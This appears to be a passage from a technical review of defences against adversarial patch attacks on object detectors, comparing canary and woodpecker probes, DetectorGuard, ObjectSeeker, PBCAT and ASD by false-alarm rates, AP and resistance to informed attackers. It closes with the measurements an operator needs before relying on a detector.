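*Fight Fire with Fire* describes a defence that acts on either of two probes. Both start by looking for weak boxes that a hiding patch may have pushed below the usual confidence threshold, as APEX does. For YOLO models, the defence collects unreported boxes that score above 0.05. If there are none, it treats the image as clean and stops.

Otherwise the defence places a canary at or near each of these boxes. A canary is an object optimised so that the model should fail to detect it near a patch. If the model misses even one canary, the defence raises an alarm.

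If the model finds all of them, the defence tries a woodpecker instead. The woodpecker starts as random noise and is trained to make the model detect people hidden by a patch. A new person in the model's output also raises an alarm.

The researchers tested the probes on 6,800 images with digital patches, on the 1,960 photographs of printed patches, and on clean counterparts of both. On 6,071 distinct clean images, the canary raised false alarms on 4.9%, the woodpecker on 1.4%, and the combination on 5.5%.

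The two probes' errors were far from independent. Since their error rates of 4.9% and 1.4% add up to 6.3%, both probes must have been wrong on about 0.8% of the images, or roughly 50. If the errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about four images. A system that required both probes to agree before raising an alarm would therefore have had a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% instead of 0.07%.

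The shared first step explains part of the overlap. The defence tests only images that contain a weak box, and just 15.5% of the clean images did. More than a third of those caused a false alarm. A scene full of half-hidden people could produce weak boxes in most frames, and the overall false-alarm rate might then be much higher than 5.5%.

The canary and the woodpecker also miss the same patches more often than chance would predict. *Fight Fire with Fire* gives F1 scores rather than recall, but recall can be calculated from the F1 score and the false-alarm rate when there is one clean image for each patched one. For the attacks used to train the probes, the canary missed about 4% of patches, the woodpecker 18%, and the combination 1.8%. If the two probes' errors were independent, the combination would have missed only 0.7%.

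If one image in 10,000 contained a patch, only about 0.2% of the combination's alarms would be true, even with a recall of 98%. The defence can process about 10 frames a second, and at that speed a 5.5% false alarm rate means nearly 2,000 falsely flagged frames an hour.

The combination did much better on the printed patches, with F1 scores between 0.995 and 1.000. That is about eight errors in 3,920 photographs, half with a patch and half without. Even if all eight were false alarms, the false alarm rate on the photographs without a patch would be only 0.4%. The photographs were staged, showing a person holding a patch or the same kind of scene without it, so they may have contained fewer of the distant and half-hidden people that produce weak boxes.

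Besides the canary's false alarm against a complex background, the paper shows one from the woodpecker, when the model mistook a small area near the edge of the image for a person. It also shows a miss by each probe. The canary missed a weak patch that the woodpecker caught. In another image, the woodpecker failed to bring back a hidden person, but the patch disturbed the canary.

These two misses show why it helps to raise an alarm when either probe fires. This rule can't correct the false alarms, because one mistaken probe is enough to set one off.

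False-alarm rates also vary widely between tests of the same detector. SAC, the trained segmenter, falsely flagged 0.4% of the clean images in *Fight Fire with Fire* but 32% to 42% of the clean videos in the shopping-cart test. The scenes differed, and the two teams may have trained SAC differently or used different definitions of an alarm. An operator can't expect a rate from either paper to hold for another camera.

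Training the probes for a particular place may help. When the researchers trained them on 20 photographs from each indoor or outdoor setting, the canary, the woodpecker and the two combined raised no false alarms there. The researchers don't say how many clean photographs they tested, so we can't use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the true rate.

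## How well does a detector with these errors protect a system?

How much harm an error does depends on how the system responds to a flag. In the pedestrian crossing example, a man wearing a hiding patch has a bright poster behind him. If the camera belongs to a driverless car, the car might black out whatever the patch detector flags and drive on, or it might treat each flag as an alarm.

| Error | The car removes flagged regions | The car raises an alarm |
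|---|---|---|
| Miss | The man stays hidden | The man stays hidden, and nobody learns of the attack |
| False alarm | The car may delete a sign, a bag or a pedestrian | The car stops or calls for help when there is no attack |
| Mislocalisation | Part of the patch stays, or part of the man disappears | The alarm is still correct |

When a system removes the regions its detector flags, a false alarm can have the same effect as a hiding attack, even with no attacker. If the detector flags a pedestrian's patterned coat, the system deletes a person whom the protected model would have found. The model then reports an empty crossing, and its output shows no sign of a problem. The same coat will usually trigger the detector in the next frame too.

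The system could reduce this risk by keeping the boxes from both the original and the altered picture, much as Saliuitl keeps its earlier detections. Any pedestrian the model found in the original would then stay detected after removal, but the model has to run twice, and attacks that make false objects appear still succeed.

An alarm needs a response. Xiang and Mittal (2021) suggest in *DetectorGuard* that a car could hand control back to its driver, which works only if there is a driver ready to take over. The car could instead stop by itself, but if a poster set off the alarm, the car blocks the road needlessly and may be hit from behind. A guard watching a screen can dismiss a false alarm in seconds. But when patches are rare, nearly all alarms are false, and a guard who has dismissed a hundred of them may dismiss a real patch too.

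An attacker can also exploit false alarms. If a car stops whenever the detector flags a patch, the attacker can halt it with a picture that the detector mistakes for a patch, even if the picture doesn't fool the protected model.

### Clean and attacked images side by side

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* gives the AP for people under hiding attacks, and its supplement gives the AP on clean images. Both values are averages over 11 protected models.

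| Defence | Clean images | Hiding attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 30.74 |
| SAC | 92.70 | 60.88 |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.69 | 63.12 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 |
| Zmask | 90.99 | 56.71 |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 58.85 |
| LGS | 86.64 | 71.58 |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 56.23 |

Better protection does not always mean lower accuracy on clean images. NAPGuard loses almost no AP on clean images, and its AP under attack is within a point of that of NutNet, which loses 3.3 points on clean images. DIFFender loses the most AP on clean images and also has the lowest AP under attack. Across the nine defences, the correlation between AP lost on clean images and AP under attack is slightly negative, at about −0.2.

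With a single detector, an operator setting the threshold still has to trade missed patches against false alarms. SAC and Ad-YOLO reduce accuracy on clean images only slightly, but this is partly because they flag little. SAC, for example, misses most patches unlike those it trained on.

The results behind these averages differ widely between protected models. DIFFender lowered the clean AP of DDETR from 92 to 76. NutNet had the best overall average under attack, but with YOLOv7 it lowered the clean AP from 96 to 87 and left the AP under attack at 64, slightly below the 65 with no defence. An operator using YOLOv7 would have done better with NAPGuard, which reached an AP of 78 under attack and did not measurably lower the clean AP.

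Some defences are also too slow for real-time use. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so a moving car could not use it despite its high AP. NutNet is among the fastest defences.

The undefended AP of 30.74 probably makes the defences look more helpful than they are, because it seems to come from a harsher selection of attacks than the defended figures do. Zheng and colleagues report separate results for five of the eight attacks that they ran against every model. Without a defence, AP averaged 52 under those five, so the average over all eight would be about 32 even if the other three had reduced AP to zero. On the five attacks, the average gain was about 25 points for NutNet and PAD, 23 for NAPGuard, 9 for SAC and 8 for DIFFender. The table shows gains of 45 to 46 points for NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard.

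With these smaller gains, we can estimate how common attacks would have to be before a defence improves the average result. If a share $b$ of the images is under attack, the defence pays off when

$$b \times \text{gain under attack} > (1-b) \times \text{loss on clean images}$$

Attacks would have to affect about 12% of images for NutNet and about 5% for PAD. For NAPGuard, about 0.1% would be enough, though its loss is so small that rounding affects this figure. All three figures are rough because AP is not a simple average over images.

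### What the AP for people leaves out

The AP for people ignores false alarms on other objects, so it may be enough for a shop that counts visitors, but not for a car, which also needs to detect traffic lights and bicycles. For the images taken from COCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of object, researchers could report the loss for each kind.

The measure can also be too strict. If a defence removes most of a pedestrian from the image and the model then draws a small box around the head and shoulders, the box may fail the IoU test and count as an error, even though it would be enough to make a car brake. For this reason, Xiang and Mittal count detecting part of an object as a success.

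### Black, grey or repainted

Once the detector has marked a region, what fills it makes little difference in the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues compared black, grey and repainted regions. Black did better than grey, and repainting helped some defences and hurt others, but the result depended mostly on the defence itself. Zheng and colleagues argue that the goal is to stop the patch from working, so there is no need to spend time restoring the exact pixels.

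In tests of SATED, much of the gain came from repainting, which conflicts with the finding that filling matters little. That finding may hold only for simpler methods, since SATED's image generator may be better at redrawing the parts of a person that the patch covered.

Repainting a flagged area can hide a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags a child's bicycle on a crossing and the generator paints plausible road over it, nothing in the altered picture shows the protected model or a human viewer that an object was removed. A black square would at least show that something is missing, and a later check could treat that area as unknown.

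### Attackers who know the defence

All the results so far in this section come from patches made to fool the protected model, not the patch detector. An attacker who knows which detector is in use can design a patch to fool both. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, such attackers got past many of the defences.

- SAC was easy to bypass. Among the defences that detect or segment patches, only PAD was largely unaffected.
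- DIFFender held up better than NutNet. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of its diffusion model, which makes an attack harder to optimise.
- Jedi and Zmask were also relatively robust, because a patch that avoids high entropy or excessive activation tends to be a weaker attack.
- LGS was easier to bypass, because effective patches can do without the sharp pixel changes it looks for.

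The robustness of Jedi and Zmask is the most reassuring, because an attacker who evades the detector also weakens the attack. PAD's robustness is harder to judge because the researchers could not attack its large segmenter directly and used an indirect method instead. One failed attack does not show that others would fail. Xiang and Mittal point out that many defences against older kinds of attack later failed against attackers who knew the defence.

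Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *PBCAT*, with Faster R-CNN as the protected model. The table shows the AP for people on INRIA-Person when informed attackers made patches with the AdvPatch method.

| Defence | Clean images | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 |
| LGS | 95.9 | 24.1 |
| Ad-YOLO | 90.0 | 39.0 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 |

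Jedi did best here, although the paper's text describes SAC as the best of the existing defences that don't retrain the protected model. LGS did worse than no defence. NAPGuard gained only 10 points, even though it was one of the strongest defences in APDE's ordinary tests.

SAC's fairly good result conflicts with its failure in APDE. The two teams used different attacks and images, so neither result shows how well SAC would resist a determined attacker. Each figure is an upper limit on SAC's robustness, because a better attack could lower it.

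Li and colleagues also tested adversarial textures, which cover a person's clothes instead of one small area. The AP stayed below 5 with every detector in the table. Removal can do little better against these textures, because erasing all of someone's clothes erases most of the person.

### DetectorGuard: a guarantee for some objects

The proof behind a certified defence covers particular objects rather than whole images, and the defence doesn't need to find the patch. DetectorGuard, for example, looks for objects in two ways and raises an alarm when the results conflict.

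An ordinary object detector draws boxes as usual. A second network judges each part of the image separately and produces a map of where objects seem to be, without saying what they are. Each of its features depends on a region of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can corrupt only a few of them. Along each side, the number of corrupted features is at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

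where $p$ is the width of the patch, $r$ the width of the region that each feature depends on, and $s$ the distance between neighbouring regions. With $p = 32$, $r = 33$ and $s = 8$, the patch corrupts at most 8 by 8 features. A picture of 416 by 416 pixels has 48 by 48, so this is less than 3% of them.

DetectorGuard also sets negative values to zero, so a hiding patch, whatever its pattern, can at worst reduce the corrupted values on the map to zero. DetectorGuard raises an alarm if a large cluster on the map has no box from the ordinary detector. If a box has no matching cluster, it keeps the box, so objects the second network misses do no harm on clean images.

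To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal first check that the ordinary detector finds it in the clean image. Then, for every allowed patch position, they set the affected features to zero and check whether a cluster remains over the object. If a cluster remains every time, DetectorGuard is certain to detect at least part of the object or raise an alarm, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

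The table gives results with YOLOv4 and one patch of 32 by 32 pixels. PASCAL VOC contains everyday objects and KITTI contains driving scenes. The last three columns give the share of objects certified for each patch position.

| Images | AP without / with DetectorGuard | False alarms on clean images | Patch far away | Patch nearby | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 92.9 / 92.4 | 4.0% | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
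| COCO | 73.6 / 73.4 | 1.6% | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| KITTI | 93.1 / 92.4 | 1.7% | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |

The last column matters most for hiding patches, because people usually wear them. That column includes at most one object in 13. The other objects are not necessarily vulnerable, because the test is severe. The patch may sit on a person's face or completely cover a small object, and 44.5% of the objects in COCO take up less of the image than the patch does.

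The false-alarm rates apply at a confidence threshold where YOLOv4 finds 80% of the objects (60% for COCO). At 10 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1.7% would mean about 600 flagged frames an hour. Xiang and Mittal could certify more objects by making the map more sensitive, but that would cause more false alarms. DetectorGuard takes about as long as the ordinary detector if each network has its own graphics card, and about twice as long if they share one.

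DetectorGuard's main guarantee covers a single patch. In a test on 50 images, using a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean images, DetectorGuard certified 8.7% of objects against one patch of 32 by 32 pixels on the object. It certified 3.1% against two patches of 24 by 24 pixels, which have about the same total area. The two-patch test covered only a sixteenth of the possible pairs of positions, because there are more than ten billion pairs at full resolution.

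### ObjectSeeker and the price of a proof

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) masks parts of the image without knowing the shape, size or location of the patch, so that at least one masked version should hide the whole patch. An ordinary object detector then runs on the masked images. A separate procedure determines which objects the system is certain to detect under any attack within its limits. For those objects, the system guarantees detection, rather than either detection or an alarm.

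ObjectSeeker also assumes a single patch. When Zheng and colleagues tested it, they had to fix the number of patches and limit their size. They report that the computation needed to try every location grows exponentially with the number of patches. The table compares AP for people under the T-SEA attack, with Faster R-CNN as the protected model.

| Defence | One patch | Two patches |
|---|---|---|
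| None | 43.67 | 41.04 |
| SAC | 67.35 | 65.62 |
| DetectorGuard | 70.63 | 70.04 |
| ObjectSeeker | 71.45 | 71.03 |
| PAD | 84.74 | 81.31 |
| NAPGuard | 85.92 | 84.14 |
| NutNet | 86.12 | 83.57 |

The certified defences lost less than a point when a second patch was added, but the best patch detectors still scored more than 10 points higher. This comparison doesn't test the main advantage of certification, because the attackers had not adapted their patches to the defences. AP is also a poor measure of DetectorGuard, because it has no natural way to credit a correct alarm, and Zheng and colleagues don't explain how they scored alarms.

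### Training the protected model to resist patches

Adversarial training changes the protected model instead of adding a detector in front of it. The researchers train the model on attacked images with the correct labels, so that it learns to find people despite the patches. Li and colleagues write the basic form as

$$\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\delta} \; L(f_{\theta}(x + \delta \odot M), y)\right]$$

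Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ measures its errors, and $M$ is a mask that limits the change $\delta$ to one region. The inner step searches for a patch that increases the errors, and the outer step adjusts the model to reduce them.

During training, PBCAT adds a faint disturbance over the whole image and concentrates the patch on the areas that affect the model most. About half of the objects get a patch, so the model also sees objects without patches. The trained model doesn't flag or remove anything, so it can't raise a false alarm or mark the wrong area, but it also can't warn the operator of an attack.

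With Faster R-CNN, PBCAT raised the AP for people under the informed AdvPatch attack from 37.3 to 77.6, while clean AP fell only from 96.2 to 95.4. Under the texture attack AdvTexture, AP rose from 0.2 to 60.2. Training on square patches alone gave an AP of 35.4 under AdvPatch, slightly worse than no defence, and adding the faint disturbance raised it to 72.8.

How much PBCAT helps depends on the model. Under the AdvPatch attack, it raised the AP of DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, from 2.4 to 56.3, but raised that of FCOS, a single-stage detector, only from 53.9 to 58.0.

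An operator must also be able to retrain the model. Retraining Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards. PBCAT starts from a network already adversarially trained on a large set of photographs. Li and colleagues did not test any YOLO models because no such network was available for them.

### Blurring suspicious regions instead of deleting them

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines adversarial training with a simple patch detector called ASD. ASD still has to locate suspicious regions, but its mistakes should do less harm than those of a detector that blacks those regions out.

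ASD uses a wavelet transform, which measures how much neighbouring areas differ at several scales. At the finest scale it compares single pixels, and at each coarser scale it compares areas twice as wide. ASD blurs any place where the difference exceeds a threshold at any scale. This may remove the pattern from a T-shirt, but it usually leaves the outline of the person.

Small objects are the exception, because at a coarse scale a distant person's outline can look like part of a suspicious pattern, and ASD may blur the whole person. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the protected model four times, once on the original picture and three times with masks that include progressively coarser scales, and merge the boxes. If the model finds a person in the original picture, that person's box can then be kept even when a mask wrongly covers them.

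The table gives the AP for detecting people with an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, alone and with two added defences. All attackers knew the full system. AdvTshirt is a patch on a deforming T-shirt, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover all the clothes.

| System | Clean images | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 95.96 | 55.46 | 9.59 | 29.08 | 39.59 |
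| With NAPGuard | 96.07 | 82.13 | 36.84 | 27.57 | 41.31 |
| With ASD | 96.12 | 88.00 | 62.04 | 70.08 | 54.64 |

NAPGuard did much better here than in the test by Li and colleagues, where it defended an ordinary Faster R-CNN and reached 47. An attacker facing a more resistant model may need a more conspicuous patch, which is easier to detect. ASD's performance also depends on the model it protects. The best-informed attack lowered the AP to 58.78 with an ordinary model, compared with 88.00 with the trained model.

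Zhang and colleagues argue that the two parts complement each other because ASD handles strong patterns and the trained model handles faint ones. They prove that a small change to the pixels gives small wavelet values, but this doesn't imply their conclusion that a pattern with small wavelet values must be a small change. Repainting a red wall blue, for example, changes every pixel a great deal but leaves the wavelet values inside the wall at zero. The case for the combination therefore rests on the experiments, in which it withstood three kinds of informed attack.

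Adding ASD reduces accuracy on clean images more than the AP for people suggests. Across all of COCO's object classes, and with stricter IoU thresholds, it lowered the mean AP from 37.4 to 34.9. Adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy far more. The adversarially trained YOLOv8 had an AP for people of only 66 on clean pictures, although ordinary YOLO models usually score above 90 on similar ones. The ASD results don't include PBCAT, which comes from the same research group, so it isn't clear which of the two protects better under identical attacks.

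### What to measure before relying on a detector

An operator can't predict from the published averages how a detector will behave with a particular model and camera, as the example of NutNet and YOLOv7 shows. Three measurements would let the operator predict most of this.

The operator should measure the miss rate on harmful patches, meaning those that make its own model fail when there is no defence. The set should include printed patches at realistic distances, patches unlike those in the detector's training data, and patches made by a tester who knows the detector. For each patch, the operator should record both whether the detector flagged it and whether the protected model recovered, because a flag is enough to raise an alarm but doesn't show that removing the patch worked. If the detector catches all of 300 independent harmful patches, its true miss rate on patches of that kind could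 still be as high as 1%.

Measuring false alarms requires patch-free footage from the camera's intended location, recorded at different hours and in different weather. The operator should set the detector's threshold on one part of the footage and count false alarms on another, treating alarms in neighbouring frames as one event. For a system that raises alarms, the important measures are how many times a day someone has to respond and how long each response takes.

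The harm done by removal is the easiest to measure, because measuring it doesn't require labelled images. The operator can run the protected model on the clean footage with and without removal and compare the boxes for every kind of object. Some differences will be corrections, such as a false box that disappears, so a person should check a sample. The operator should count short and long losses separately, because missing a pedestrian for a single frame is a smaller problem than missing one for two seconds while they cross the road.
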